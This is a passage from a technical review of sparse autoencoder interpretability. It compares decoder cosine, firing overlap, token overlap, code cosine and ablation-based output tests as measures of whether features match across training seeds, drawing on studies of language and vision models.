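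The study attributes the mismatch to sparsity. A model's activations cluster around a mean direction, so an encoder row close to that direction would make its feature active almost everywhere. Encoder rows are nearly at right angles to the mean, with median angles of 88 to 93 degrees, but so are decoder directions, at 90 to 94 degrees. Avoiding the mean therefore can't account for most of the gap between the two. As another reason, Bussmann and Leask mention that an encoder row has to limit interference from other features as well as detect its own. If this is right, the encoder row depends on the rest of the dictionary, which varies from seed to seed.

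*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* also gives a reason why training allows several features in one dictionary to share a decoder direction. Two features with the same encoder row and similar biases are active together, so the SAE could replace them with a single feature that writes the sum of their directions, leaving one fewer feature active. Merging two features that share a decoder direction but are active at different positions would not reduce the number of active features at any position.

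#### Thresholds and competition

Two features with the same encoder row and decoder direction can be active at very different numbers of positions if their biases differ. If the biases are −1 and −3 in a ReLU SAE, the first feature is active wherever w · x exceeds 1, and the second only where it exceeds 3. If that happens at 1,000 and 100 positions respectively, the firing Jaccard is 0.1. The top-20 token lists are still identical, because both features rank positions by w · x. Token overlap and decoder cosine are therefore high even though the firing Jaccard is low. The same can happen in JumpReLU SAEs, because each feature has its own threshold.

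Under TopK, a feature is active only if its value is among the k largest at that token position, so the cutoff varies from token to token. With k = 2 and values of 5, 3 and 2, the feature with a value of 3 is active. If another run splits the strongest feature into two, with values of 4 and 3.5, the feature with a value of 3 ranks third and its code is zero, even though its encoder row, bias and decoder direction are the same in both runs.

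This effect follows from the definition of TopK, but its share of the disagreement between seeds is unknown. Gerasimov and colleagues compared TopK with BatchTopK, which keeps the largest values across a whole batch of tokens and so allows more active features at some positions than at others. The two had almost identical shares of unstable directions, at 9.8% and 9.7%. Competition within each position therefore seems to make little difference to whether directions reappear, but the comparison doesn't cover where features fire. Codes can also be wrong without this competition, as they were in Choi and colleagues' ReLU SAEs even when the directions were almost exactly right.

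#### Absorption

Training an SAE for sparsity also encourages absorption, in which a specific feature replaces a general one on some tokens. Suppose run A has one feature for words starting with L and another for lions, and both are active on " lion". In run B, the L feature is inactive on " lion", and the lion feature adds both directions to the reconstruction. Run B reconstructs the activation just as well with one active feature instead of two.

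Suvorikova and colleagues analyze an idealized version. A share φ of the general feature's energy (its mean squared code) comes from inputs where the specific feature is also active. In the second SAE, the general feature is silent on all those inputs and unchanged on the rest. It follows that the code cosine between the two general features is

√(1 − φ)

while their decoder cosine stays at 1. If the specific feature absorbs half of the energy, the code cosine falls to 0.71. Their transport method sends the remaining share, 1 − φ, to the general feature of the other run and the absorbed share to the specific feature, so it keeps track of where the missing activations went.

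The two lion features have the opposite problem. They are active at exactly the same positions, but run B's also writes the L direction. If the L and lion contributions are at right angles and have sizes a and b, the decoder cosine between the two lion features is

b / √(a² + b²)

This is 0.71 when the contributions are equal and 0.45 when the L contribution is twice as large. Absorption can therefore cause both kinds of disagreement in the same pair of runs. The L features match in direction but differ in which tokens they are active on, while the lion features are active on the same tokens but differ in direction.

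The L features might still have the same top tokens if " lion" was never among the strongest activations. Token overlap is a poor way to detect absorption because the absorbed cases may be anywhere in the list of activations.

#### One direction shared among several features

Splitting can produce features that match in direction but activate on different tokens, if the parts keep the original direction. In Suvorikova and colleagues' model of a split, all the parts have the original feature's decoder direction and divide its inputs among them. But the weekday features each have their own direction. So the kind of disagreement a split produces depends on how far the specific features' directions move from the general feature's.

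*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* calls it feature sharding when several features have nearly the same direction but are active in different contexts. In an SAE with 65,536 features on Pythia-160M, feature 41902 is active on "the", while feature 46571 is active on possessives such as "its" and "whose". Their decoder cosine is 0.74, but their encoder cosine is 0.21. In a sample of 192 texts, the first was active at 316 positions and the second at 57. They were both active at seven of these positions, which gives a firing Jaccard of 0.019.

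To find out how common such pairs are, the study sorted pairs of features within the same SAE by how their firing positions overlap. It counted a pair's positions as largely separate if the firing Jaccard was at most 0.1 and neither feature shared more than 20% of its positions with the other.

| Firing positions | Decoder cosine at least 0.7 | Decoder cosine below 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Largely separate | 21.5% | 80.0% |
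| One feature's mostly within the other's | 15.3% | 1.2% |
| Mostly the same for both | 29.9% | 2.1% |
| Partial overlap | 33.3% | 16.7% |

Pairs with similar directions are much more likely than other pairs to be active at the same positions, but the positions largely coincide in only 30% of them. Another 21.5% have separate positions, though not all of these are cases of sharding. In another sample, only about 3% of the pairs with similar directions had both separate positions and clearly different encoder rows. The remaining pattern, nested positions, appears in 15.3% of pairs and isn't always absorption, since different thresholds would also produce it.

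We can't apply these figures directly to pairs of features from different runs. Training discourages two features in the same dictionary from doing the same job, because that wastes capacity, but nothing discourages separate runs from learning the same feature.

#### Matches between seeds usually fire together

Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) directly tested pairs of features from different seeds in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*. They trained TopK SAEs with 8,192 features on Pythia-70M, using three seeds and a billion tokens, and called a feature stable if it had a decoder cosine of at least 0.7 with some feature in both other runs. This is less strict than requiring a match in nearly all of 95 runs. They then correlated the activations of each stable feature with those of its closest match.

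The median correlation with the closest match was 0.90, with either 64 or 128 active features per token. It was at most 0.03 with the second-closest match, the nearest feature in the same dictionary, or a random feature that was active equally often. So features whose directions match between seeds usually respond to the same tokens, while the feature with the next-closest direction usually responds to different ones.

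This is the best evidence so far on how often the second kind of disagreement occurs between seeds, and it suggests that such disagreement is uncommon among stable features. But half the pairs have a correlation below the median of 0.90, and the median doesn't show how many are far below it. The result also doesn't cover features without a match in both runs.

Mendoza-Smith found that 68% of features had almost no counterpart in a run with another seed when features were compared by the positions where they fired. Lim and colleagues' results on the same model also support short training as an explanation. Of the features in their SAEs that were clearly either stable or unstable, only 15% were stable after 50 million tokens, compared with 76% after a billion. Mendoza-Smith's SAEs trained on far fewer activations than either, although differences in layer and SAE type may also matter.

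### Which features are most exposed

As the earlier comparison of directions showed, unstable features are active less often than stable ones. They also more often respond to the spelling of words. Gerasimov and colleagues counted words in automatically generated descriptions of features, keeping only descriptions that accurately predicted whether the feature was active in new texts. The table groups features by the share of other runs in which they reappeared.

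| Word in the description | Under 5% of runs | 5–10% | 90–95% | Over 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "substring" | 38.9% | 20.9% | 12.1% | 11.3% |
| "starting" | 27.6% | 8.2% | 5.0% | 5.2% |
| "letter" | 10.8% | 6.8% | 3.6% | 3.7% |
| "phrase" | 4.1% | 20.5% | 31.3% | 32.0% |

Typical unstable features respond to words starting with "Tor" or "Div", while typical stable ones respond to reflexive pronouns or to words about peace and calm. After seeing 100 feature descriptions labelled by stability, without being told what the labels meant, GPT-5 classified 100 new ones with 88% accuracy.

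Features whose descriptions mention a substring are more likely to be unstable than other features, but most of them are stable. The table covers 1,020 unstable features in the first column and 6,547 stable ones in the last, so about 400 of the unstable features and 740 of the stable ones had "substring" in their descriptions. Across these two groups, 35% of the features with "substring" in their descriptions were unstable, compared with 10% of the others.

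The number of different tokens a feature responds to is a less reliable guide to its stability. Gerasimov and colleagues measured the entropy of the token types on which each feature was active and found that stable and unstable features each split into a low-entropy and a high-entropy group, so a narrow token list alone doesn't make a feature unstable. In the low-entropy groups, stable features respond to single words or close synonyms, while unstable ones respond mostly to punctuation and word fragments.

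Unstable features also become less common with depth, at least in some models. In GPT-2 dictionaries of 16,384 features, the unstable share fell from 22% at layer 4 to 3% at layer 10. The trend is similar in Gemma-2 but less regular in Pythia-160M. Early layers might have more spelling features, which would fit the descriptions, but the descriptions come only from layer 7.

#### Crowded features are more stable

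Lim and colleagues found that stable features were usually more crowded than unstable ones. They measured crowding as a feature's average decoder cosine with its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. They had expected the opposite, because the idea that many bases fit the same region suggests that a run could freely rotate features in crowded parts of the dictionary, making them unstable, while every run should find an isolated direction.

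Crowding was the best single predictor of stability among six that can be computed from one run. Its AUROC was 0.816, so a randomly chosen stable feature was more crowded than a randomly chosen unstable one about 82% of the time. Activation frequency alone scored 0.610, and all six predictors together scored 0.869. Crowding was also the best single predictor on GPT-2, but it scored only 0.698 there.

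Two checks count against the explanation that crowded features match more closely simply because they have more chances to match something nearby in the other run. When Lim and colleagues rotated the other run's dictionary at random, which preserves the crowding but destroys the correspondence, crowding no longer predicted which features had the closest matches (AUROC 0.501). The activations of matched features also agreed better in the most crowded tenth of the dictionary (median correlation 0.95) than in the most isolated tenth (0.87). If crowding merely produced accidental matches, agreement should have been worse in the crowded tenth.

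Lim and colleagues conjecture that crowded regions hold important concepts that every run represents with many features, while isolated features more often arise by chance from the starting weights. Their result is compatible with the finding that unstable features fill fewer dimensions, although the two seem to conflict. About 1,600 directions spread over 450 dimensions can still be far from their nearest neighbours, and stable features can fill more dimensions overall while forming tight groups within them. Both studies trained SAEs on GPT-2, but at different layers and with different numbers of features, so neither has shown both patterns in one dictionary.

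#### What this implies for token overlap

None of these studies measured token overlap separately for stable and unstable features, so this explanation is an inference. If unstable features mostly respond to fragments such as "Tor", their top lists should contain few token types. A feature in another run that responds to the same fragment would then have high token overlap with the first, whatever its direction. Pairs with the same tokens but different directions should therefore be most common among unstable features.

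Some of the descriptions suggest the opposite. One unstable feature responds to words starting with "wa", "por" or "po", and another to "Rum", "mist" and "of". These look like arbitrary groups of fragments, which another run could easily combine differently. If it did, token overlap between seeds would be low or moderate for unstable features, and both measures would show a mismatch. Combining several features from the other run should recover more of the tokens, as it did in *Sparse Readout Prism*.

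Researchers could distinguish these possibilities by measuring each unstable feature's token overlap with its best token match in another run, then comparing it with the overlap for stable features whose tokens are equally common. Overlap close to the stable level would mean that features in the two runs respond to the same fragments but write different directions. Much lower overlap would mean that the runs group the fragments differently.

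## Do matched features have the same effect when removed?

Researchers can test a match directly by removing each of the two features from the model in turn and comparing what changes. Li did this for thousands of pairs of features from SAEs trained with different seeds. Between 12% and 70% of the pairs had similar enough effects to pass, depending on the model, the layer and the number of features. A decoder cosine of 0.7 is far too low to predict that a pair will pass.

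### The output test

The test compares a feature that has code z and unit-length decoder direction d with its partner in another run, which has code z′ and direction d′. Partners are chosen by one-to-one matching on decoder cosine similarity.

1. Run the model on a set of inputs and record its output.
2. Run it again, but subtract z(t)d from the activation vector at every position t of the SAE's layer, and let the later layers work with what remains. Call the change in output δ.
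3. Start again from the original activations and subtract z′(t)d′ instead. Call the change in output δ′.
4. Compute the output error:

ε = Σ ‖δ′ − δ‖² / Σ ‖δ‖²

The sums run over all output vectors for all inputs. A pair passes if ε is at most 0.25, so the difference between the two changes can be at most half the size of the first. If removing the partner has no effect, ε is 1. If removing it has the right effect at half the strength, ε is 0.25 and the pair just passes. Each removal subtracts only one feature's contribution, so anything the SAE fails to reconstruct stays in the activation vector.

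Li applied the test to two twelve-layer vision models: DINOv2, trained on images alone, and SigLIP, trained on images with captions. Both divide an image into patches and represent each patch as an activation vector, so a patch takes the place of a token position. In each of three settings, he trained five ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty, sampled 128 features from each, and paired each feature with its partner in each of the other four SAEs. This gave 2,560 pairs per setting, which he scored on 500 held-out images.

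He first checked the test on altered copies of the SAEs. One kind reorders the features and rescales their directions and codes without changing any contribution, and all 640 pairs passed in each setting. The other kind is the shuffled copy described earlier, in which every pair has a decoder cosine of 1, and none of the 640 pairs passed.

### The error at the edited layer

We can work out how different the two removals are before the later layers process them. At the edited layer, the first removal subtracts zd and the second subtracts z′d′. Both directions have length one, so the squared difference at one position is

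‖z′d′ − zd‖² = z² + z′² − 2zz′c

where c is the decoder cosine. Summing over positions and dividing by Σz² gives the layer error:

1 + Σz′²/Σz² − 2c Σzz′/Σz²

Let r = √(Σz′²/Σz²) be the ratio of the sizes of the two codes, and let ρ be the code cosine. Then Σzz′/Σz² = rρ, and the layer error is

1 + r² − 2rcρ

A pair therefore needs similar directions, similar activation patterns and similar strengths. Some examples:

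| Decoder cosine c | Code cosine ρ | Code ratio r | Layer error | At most 0.25? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 1 | 0.195 | Yes |
| 0.95 | 0.60 | 1 | 0.86 | No |
| 0.70 | 1 | 1 | 0.60 | No |
| 0.70 | 1 | 0.70 | 0.51 | No |
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 | Just |

For given cosines, the error is smallest when r = cρ, where it equals 1 − (cρ)². A pair can therefore pass at the layer only if cρ is at least √0.75, or about 0.87. Each cosine must be at least that high, and if the two are equal, both must be at least 0.93. A pair at the usual matching threshold of 0.7 has an error of at least 0.51, even if the features are active at exactly the same positions.

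The punctuation features 5107 and 6110 have a decoder cosine of 0.65, so their layer error is at least 0.58. Feature 5107's counterpart in the third run has a cosine of 0.79, which gives an error of at least 0.38. Feature 5107 counts as consistent by its mean cosine of 0.72, but removing either counterpart would be a poor substitute for removing it.

The error can depend on which feature comes first. Swapping the two divides the error by r², because the denominator becomes the size of the other feature's contribution. If two features are identical except that the second's code is half the first's, the error is 0.25 in the original order and 1 after swapping.

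The formula also gives the error from absorption. If a specific feature absorbs a share φ of the general feature's energy and the rest stays unchanged, the general features of the two runs have c = 1 and ρ = r = √(1 − φ). Their layer error is then φ, so they pass if the specific feature has absorbed no more than a quarter of the energy. For the two lion features, one of which also writes the direction for words starting with L, the error is a²/b², where a and b are the sizes of the L and lion contributions. They pass only if the L contribution is at most half as large as the lion contribution.

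### How many pairs pass

| | DINOv2, layer 6 | SigLIP, layer 11 | DINOv2, layer 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features in each SAE | 6,144 | 6,144 | 3,072 |
| Active features per position | 552 | 223 | 76 |
| Pairs with both cosines above 0.7, of 2,560 | 512 | 1,338 | 2,016 |
| Pairs that pass, of 2,560 | 304 (12%) | 1,057 (41%) | 1,790 (70%) |
| Pass rate if both cosines are above 0.7 | 59% | 79% | 89% |
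| Features that pass in all four other SAEs, of 640 | 50 | 211 | 368 |

The two cosines in the table are the decoder cosine and the encoder cosine. No pair passed in these settings unless both were above 0.7. The settings therefore differ mainly in the share of pairs that meet this condition, which ranges from 20% to 79%. Of the pairs that meet it, 11% to 41% still failed.

Li designed the test on a fourth setting, layer 11 of DINOv2 with 6,144 features, where 41% of pairs passed. The other three settings each differ from this one in one way. Moving to layer 6 lowered the share to 12%, switching to SigLIP left it at 41%, and halving the number of features raised it to 70%. The last result fits Paulo and Belrose's finding that wider dictionaries share a smaller fraction of their features.

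The choice of 0.25 as the tolerance affects the results less than the setting does. Doubling it to 0.5 adds only four or five percentage points to each share, so most failures are not near misses. Lowering it to 0.1 reduces the shares to 7.5%, 34% and 61%. On 500 new images, almost the same numbers of pairs passed as before (316, 1,045 and 1,783).

More training data might raise the shares. Each SAE trained on patches from only 4,000 images. These gave at most about a million distinct activation vectors, and training repeated each vector at least about 80 times. Repeating a small sample can keep agreement in direction low, as it did in the experiments on Pythia-70M.

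#### The same features tend to pass everywhere

If every feature in a setting were equally likely to pass, we would expect fewer than 1, about 19 and about 153 of the 640 features to pass in all four other SAEs. The actual numbers are 50, 211 and 368, so some features have reliable substitutes in other runs, while many have none.

The reliable features also tend to reconstruct more variance than other features. In one SAE from layer 6 of DINOv2, the 12 sampled features that passed in every other run make up 0.2% of the dictionary but reconstruct 0.6% of the layer's variance. In all five SAEs for that layer, and in four of the five for SigLIP, the reliable features reconstructed more variance than any of 200 random sets of the same size from the sample. This held for only one of five SAEs with narrower dictionaries.

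Gerasimov and colleagues found a similar asymmetry in language models. Stable features carried most of the information that matters for reconstruction and prediction, while individual unstable features had weak effects. Their stability measure uses only decoder cosine, so this result shows that the features that reappear are more important, but not that a stable feature and its partner have the same effect.

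#### What the controls rule out

Almost no control pairs passed. When the second SAE had random decoder directions, none of the 3,200 pairs in each setting passed. Li also trained SAEs on random vectors with the same covariance as the real activations, and one of 5,120 pairs passed. When he kept the trained SAEs but paired each feature with another feature's partner, none of 4,608 pairs passed.

These controls show that the test is not lenient, but they are weak because random directions had almost no chance of passing. In 768 dimensions, the best cosine between a feature and 6,144 random directions is about 0.15, which puts the layer error at 0.98 or more. A harder control would pair each feature with its second-closest match in the other run, as Lim and colleagues did when they compared activations.

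#### Combining several features rarely helps

A feature that no single feature in the other run matches well might have split into several there, and removing all of them together might reproduce its effect. Li tested this in two ways. The first selects at most eight features from the other SAE, adding at each step the one that most improves the match at the edited layer. The second uses ridge regression to fit a weighted sum of all the features in the other SAE.

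Replacing the single partner with up to eight features or with the regression made little difference. In the narrower DINOv2 dictionaries, 1,790 pairs passed with the single partner, 1,795 with up to eight features and 1,852 with the regression. Across the three settings, 3,814 pairs had at least one cosine of 0.7 or below, and the regression rescued 17 of them. Splitting into a few features therefore explains few of the failures in these SAEs.

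In *Sparse Readout Prism*, by contrast, up to three features from another run recovered most of a feature's top tokens. The two results come from very different models, but they are compatible, because features can recover the right tokens without having the strengths and directions needed to reproduce the effect.

### Can cheaper measures predict the result?

The output test has to run the later layers for every removal. At layer 6 of DINOv2, this took 1.08 seconds per pair on 500 images, while computing the layer error took 0.01 seconds once the activations were available. For a full dictionary of 6,144 features, the output test would take nearly two hours and the layer error about a minute.

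Li compared two ways to predict which pairs pass. The cosine rule requires a decoder cosine of at least 0.96 and an encoder cosine of at least 0.71, thresholds he chose on the fourth setting and then kept fixed. The layer rule requires a layer error of at most 0.25. The cosine rule was wrong about 57 to 86 of the 2,560 pairs in each setting, and the layer rule was wrong about 23 to 34.

Both rules are accurate, but the decoder rule needs a threshold of 0.96 instead of the usual 0.7. This agrees with the formula, which requires a decoder cosine of at least 0.96 for a pair with a code cosine of 0.90 to pass at the layer. Lim and colleagues found a median activation correlation of 0.90 between stable features and their closest matches.

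Most of the cosine rule's mistakes are pairs that it predicts will fail but that pass. At layer 6 of DINOv2, 53 of its 57 mistakes were of this kind, and they made up 17% of the pairs that passed. This is the safer kind of mistake for someone planning to edit a model, because they miss a usable match rather than accept a bad one.

Li devised the layer rule after seeing the results, which could have favoured it. But its advantage held on new images and on a second sample of features, where it misjudged 32 to 38 pairs and the cosine rule misjudged 58 to 63. There is little room for further improvement, because the output test gave different results on the two halves of the original 500 images for 28 to 46 pairs.

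It is less clear how much the output test adds to the two cosines. Before running the main experiments, Li set a margin by which the agreement between the test's results on the two halves should exceed the agreement between the cosine rule and the test. One of the three settings met the margin, by a single pair, and none did on the new images. In these SAEs, strict thresholds on both cosines predict the effect of removal almost as well as repeating the test does.

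#### Which part of the layer error matters most?

The next table gives each rule's number of wrong predictions among 2,560 pairs on the new images. All rules except the last, a baseline, use thresholds fitted on the fourth setting.

| Rule | DINOv2, layer 6 | SigLIP, layer 11 | DINOv2, layer 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoder and encoder cosine | 65 | 56 | 81 |
| Layer error | 42 | 27 | 28 |
| Layer error with c set to 1 | 33 | 54 | 37 |
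| Code cosine alone | 41 | 57 | 45 |
| Code ratio alone | 1,102 | 594 | 328 |
| Always predict the more common result | 316 | 1,045 | 777 |

Code cosine alone does about as well as the two weight cosines together, or better. Adding decoder cosine to code cosine halves the mistakes for SigLIP but slightly increases them at layer 6 of DINOv2. But these pairs were already matched by direction, so the result doesn't mean that code cosine would be enough to find matches without using direction.

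Suvorikova and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect codes to matter more than directions at the output. Suppose that the later layers act as one fixed linear map J. The similarity between the effects of removing two features is then

ρ · cos(Jd, Jd′)

The code cosine ρ sets an upper limit on this similarity, whatever the directions. Decoder cosine doesn't limit it, because J can bring two different directions closer together or move two similar ones apart. Under this approximation, the output error is at least 1 − ρ², so a pair with a code cosine below 0.87 can't pass the output test, though a pair with a decoder cosine that low might.

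Real later layers are nonlinear and respond differently to different inputs, so this is only a guide. It may help explain why decoder cosine added nothing at layer 6 of DINOv2. Six more layers process the activations there, compared with one in the other two settings, so the original angles can change more. Three settings are too few to confirm this.

#### When the later layers change the answer

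Li looked for pairs that consistently passed at the edited layer and failed at the output, or the reverse. He found eight candidates and scored them on a third set of images. Under his criterion, the layer and output results still disagreed for only one pair, the one mentioned earlier with a layer error of 0.178 and an output error of 0.451.

Removing the partner in that pair changes the output about as much as removing the original feature does (1.08 times), but in a somewhat different way. The similarity between the two changes falls from 0.92 at the edited layer to 0.79 at the output. Most of the increase in error happens before the model's final normalization, by which point the error is already 0.408.

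Later layers can also reduce a difference. In six of the eight candidates, the error was smaller at the output than at the edited layer. One pair's error fell from 0.327 to 0.238, so the pair failed at the edited layer but passed at the output.

A researcher with many pairs to check could run the output test only on those where the cosine rule and the layer rule disagree, which are 37 to 68 of the 2,560 pairs in each setting. Of the predictions accepted without a test, 13 to 27 would be wrong.

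### Other evidence on direction and effect

Three other studies compare the similarity of features with their effects on a model, but none removes matched features from different seeds. They compare features either with known concepts or with features in other layers.

*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* uses a small artificial model that compresses 32 known concepts into eight dimensions and represents 22 of them well. The study matched each of the 22 to the SAE feature with the closest direction and removed that feature. It then divided the drop in the concept's output by the average change in the other concepts. A high ratio means the removal mainly affected the intended concept.

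Across two SAEs, one good and one deliberately poor, decoder cosine had a correlation of 0.66 with the logarithm of this ratio. After both SAEs were retrained and only features active for their concept were included, the correlation was 0.86 in the good SAE and 0.47 in the poor one. Decoder cosine was therefore less informative in the poor SAE, where a check was most needed, although each correlation is based on only about 20 features.

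Removing some features had no effect because they were never active when their concept was present. This was true of 17 of the 22 matches in the first run of the poor SAE. That count includes matches with low cosines, so it overstates the problem for researchers who apply a cosine threshold. After retraining, 18 matches had a cosine of at least 0.90, and three of those features were never active. In the good SAE, two of 22 were never active, despite cosines above 0.999.

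Those two failures occurred because the matching used absolute cosines. The artificial model stores some pairs of concepts in opposite directions, and the SAE learned one feature for each pair. Each of these features has an absolute cosine of almost 1 with both concepts, but it can be active for only one of them because its activation is never negative. The signed cosine with the other concept would have been close to −1, which would have ruled out the match.

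Although these two directions failed the removal test, they were useful for steering, which adds a direction to the activations instead of removing one. Pushing the activations opposite to the feature's direction raised the output of the missing concept by more than 200 times the average change in the others.

The study also tried the method on a published GPT-2 SAE, using 83 concepts defined by example prompts. Only seven concepts had a feature with a cosine of at least 0.5, which is too few to estimate a rate, and one of those features was never active.

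#### Features in different layers

*Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery* studies which features activate other features in the next layer of Pythia-160M. It considers triples of an earlier feature, a feature of the feedforward block's output, and a later feature. For each triple, it removes the feedforward feature and measures how much the later feature's code changes. A change of at least two standard deviations counts as strong.

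Of 38,125 triples with strong effects, 88.0% had a decoder cosine below 0.7 between the later feature and each of the other two. A search for high cosines would have missed these triples, so a low cosine is poor evidence against an effect in this setting. A high cosine is still good evidence for one. Among triples where the feedforward and later features had a cosine of at least 0.7, 70.2% had strong effects, compared with 14.5% of all triples.

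The figure was lower in Gemma-3-4B. Among the 30,000 highest-ranked triples, 53.6% of the strong effects had both cosines below 0.7. Neither result is much evidence about retrained SAEs. One feature can cause another without resembling it, so low cosines between causes and effects are unsurprising, but two features that are supposed to be interchangeable have to meet a stricter standard.

In *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression*, Cao, Do and Thai (2026) match features across layers. They represent each feature by the activation vectors at the positions where it activates most strongly, weighted by its code, and use optimal transport to measure the distance between two features' sets of vectors. To check the matches, they replace features in one layer's SAE with their partners from the other layer and measure how well the model predicts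 text.

For layers 12 and 13 of Gemma-2-2B, a language model judged 58.6% of these matches to be similar based on descriptions of the features, compared with 20.4% of matches by decoder cosine. Yet the prediction loss after replacement was nearly the same, at 2.74784 and 2.74774. Between layers 5 and 6 of GPT-2, even a method whose matches were judged similar only 8.6% of the time had a loss just 0.01 higher than that of Cao and colleagues' method. They nevertheless regard the replacement results as evidence that their method finds features with the same function.

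The replacement test is probably too insensitive to tell a good match from a bad one, because any single feature has little influence on average loss. The output test avoids this problem by dividing the difference between two effects by the size of the first effect. The language model's judgments depend on descriptions written from each feature's activating tokens, so they are biased towards a method that also matches by strong activations.

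### Token overlap and names

Li's experiments can't show how well token overlap predicts the effect of removing a feature, because image patches have no token types. The layer error does show that token overlap can be wrong in both directions.

The feature in the earlier example has a code of 10 at 20 positions and a code of 3 at 980 others. If its partner has the same direction and the same 20 strongest activations but is inactive everywhere else, their top-20 token lists are identical. The layer error is still 0.82, because the missing activations account for 82% of the energy. If the partner also has a code of 3 at 980 positions where the first feature is inactive, the error rises to 1.63.

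The six-word example gives the opposite result. The two features are active on the same words but rank them in reverse order, so their top-three token overlap is 0. If they also have the same decoder direction, their layer error is only 0.07. Removing either feature then has a similar effect at that layer, even though comparing short token lists would reject the match.

Feature names are the closest thing to a lexical measure in Li's data. Li named a feature after a type of object if at least half of the feature's total activation fell within the outlines of such objects in the images, and kept the name only if the same held on a second set of images. More than nine in ten features got no name, which left too few named features for the comparison he had planned between passing and failing pairs.

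The few pairs in which both features had names suggest that names can't distinguish features with different effects. The names matched in all 201 of these pairs that passed, but also in 29 of the 30 that failed. The 30 failing pairs come from a few dozen named features at most, and the names match easily because they are broad object categories.

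## Which measure can support which claim of sameness?

Researchers who compare dictionaries from different seeds define "the same feature" in different ways. Some identify a feature with its direction, some with the positions where it fires, and some with its effect on the model. Others doubt that individual features persist from run to run. Each view suits some uses of features but not others.

### A feature as a direction

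Song and colleagues call two dictionaries equivalent if reordering and rescaling the features of one gives the features of the other. The decoder matrices D and D′ then satisfy

D′ = DPS

where P reorders the columns of D and S multiplies each column by a nonzero number. Their score, PW-MCC, equals 1 when this holds exactly.

Song and colleagues' argument is partly practical. Researchers often explain a model's behaviour as a circuit of interacting features, which is hard to check if the next run has different features. They also found that features with similar directions tend to get similar descriptions. A language model described each feature in two TopK runs using the ten texts that activated it most, then rated from 1 to 10 how similar the descriptions of matched features were. The averages below come from 20 sampled pairs in each group.

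| Decoder cosine | Average similarity of descriptions |
|---|---|
| 0.07–0.11 | 1.7 |
| 0.11–0.20 | 2.2 |
| 0.20–0.34 | 3.3 |
| 0.34–0.58 | 4.1 |
| 0.58–1.00 | 8.3 |

Some pairs are exceptions within their groups. Features 8557 and 8334, from the fourth group, both respond to the word "yellow", and their descriptions got a similarity rating of 9. Their cosine is at most 0.58, so by the earlier formula their layer error is at least 0.66, far above the tolerance of 0.25. A researcher could reuse the label "yellow" in the second run, but couldn't remove one feature in place of the other.

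The main objection to defining features by direction is that it leaves out when they are active. Li's shuffled copies keep every decoder direction, so they satisfy the definition perfectly, yet no feature in them had the same effect as its match. One possible reply uses the theorem that Song and colleagues cite to support TopK. When its conditions hold, both the directions and the codes of the two dictionaries match. A shuffled copy breaks those conditions because it no longer reconstructs its inputs. But trained SAEs meet the conditions only roughly, so similar directions make similar codes likely, not certain. Lim and colleagues found a median correlation of 0.90 for stable features, which is consistent with this.

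Song and colleagues also report that matched features with high cosines tend to be active about equally often in both runs, and they treat this as evidence that the features' activations overlap. This is weak evidence, because two features can each be active at 1% of positions and never be active together.

### A feature as a firing pattern

Yang argues that a feature's identity lies in the tokens on which it fires. To compare two features, Yang records their codes at 50,000 token positions of Wikipedia text and takes the cosine between the two lists. This method compares codes position by position rather than measuring the overlap of token types, so the argument supports activation measures but not token overlap.

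Yang's case against decoder matching comes from one SAE with 2,048 features, saved repeatedly over 20,000 training steps. The matched decoder cosines between successive checkpoints stayed between 0.984 and 1.000, and even the random starting directions matched the final ones at 0.895. The matched code cosine with the finished SAE stayed near its starting value of 0.13 for about the first 200 steps, then reached 0.92 by step 1,212 and 1 by about step 15,000. Decoder cosine therefore missed most of what changed during training.

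Yang gives two reasons for the high decoder cosines. Decoder directions move little between checkpoints, and when a dictionary has many more features than dimensions, each direction can have a close match among the redundant candidates. According to Yang, even two random dictionaries of this kind would pair almost perfectly, which would make matching by direction useless for comparing SAEs.

The second reason is wrong for dictionaries of this size. Yang's SAE has 2,048 directions in 768 dimensions, and the formula for random directions gives a best cosine of about 0.14. To reach 0.895 by chance, a dictionary would need more than 10²⁶⁰ random directions. Real SAEs don't pair almost perfectly either. The dictionaries that Song and colleagues compared have eight times as many features as Yang's in the same number of dimensions, yet some of their matched pairs have cosines below 0.1. In *Null-Calibrated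 Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility*, SAEs from different seeds were still close to the random baseline after a short training run.

Slow movement within one run is the better explanation. A cosine of 0.895 means a direction turned by about 26 degrees between the start and end of training. Two SAEs with separate seeds have no common starting point, so Yang's figures are weak evidence of how well decoder cosine works between them.

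Starting directions matter for SAEs that share a seed, such as those in Gemma Scope. If two SAEs start with the same direction and training rotates each copy by 26 degrees in unrelated ways, the cosine similarity between the final directions will be about 0.895², or 0.80. That would pass the usual threshold of 0.7 even if the two SAEs had learned nothing in common for that feature.

Yang is still right that a feature's activations can change a lot while its direction hardly changes. At the layer Yang studied, the model's activations have 380 times as much variance along one axis as along an average one, and this axis carries about half of the total variance. A random encoder row has a cosine of about 0.04 with that axis. Removing this small component turns the row by two degrees, so the new row has a cosine of 0.999 with the original. But the component supplied about half the variance of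 the feature's input, so the inputs before and after the change correlate at only about 0.71.

Firing patterns also don't show what a feature writes. The two lion features in the absorption example are interchangeable for detecting lions, but not for editing the model.

### A feature as an effect

Li considers two features a good match if removing either one changes the model's output in nearly the same way. This test covers direction, firing pattern and activation strength together, and it is stricter than the usual cosine thresholds.

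An effect is always the effect of a particular edit, though, and another edit can give another answer. Li chose removal because it leaves no strength to tune. Steering often adds a fixed amount s of a direction at every position, regardless of whether the feature is active. The relative error at the edited layer is then

‖sd′ − sd‖² / ‖sd‖² = 2 − 2c

where c is the decoder cosine. The codes don't appear in this formula. With the same tolerance of 0.25, a pair passes at the layer if its decoder cosine is at least 0.875. Li's shuffled copies would pass this test perfectly, although none of them passed the removal test. So two features can be interchangeable for steering but not for removal.

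The result could also depend on which part of the output we measure. Li repeated the test on the single vector per image that a classifier would use, instead of on all the patches. The shares that passed were nearly the same, at 13% to 69% compared with 12% to 70% for the patches. But predictions from measures that need less computation became less accurate. In each setting, the cosine rule was wrong on 73 to 126 of 2,560 pairs, and the layer rule was wrong on 44 to 93.

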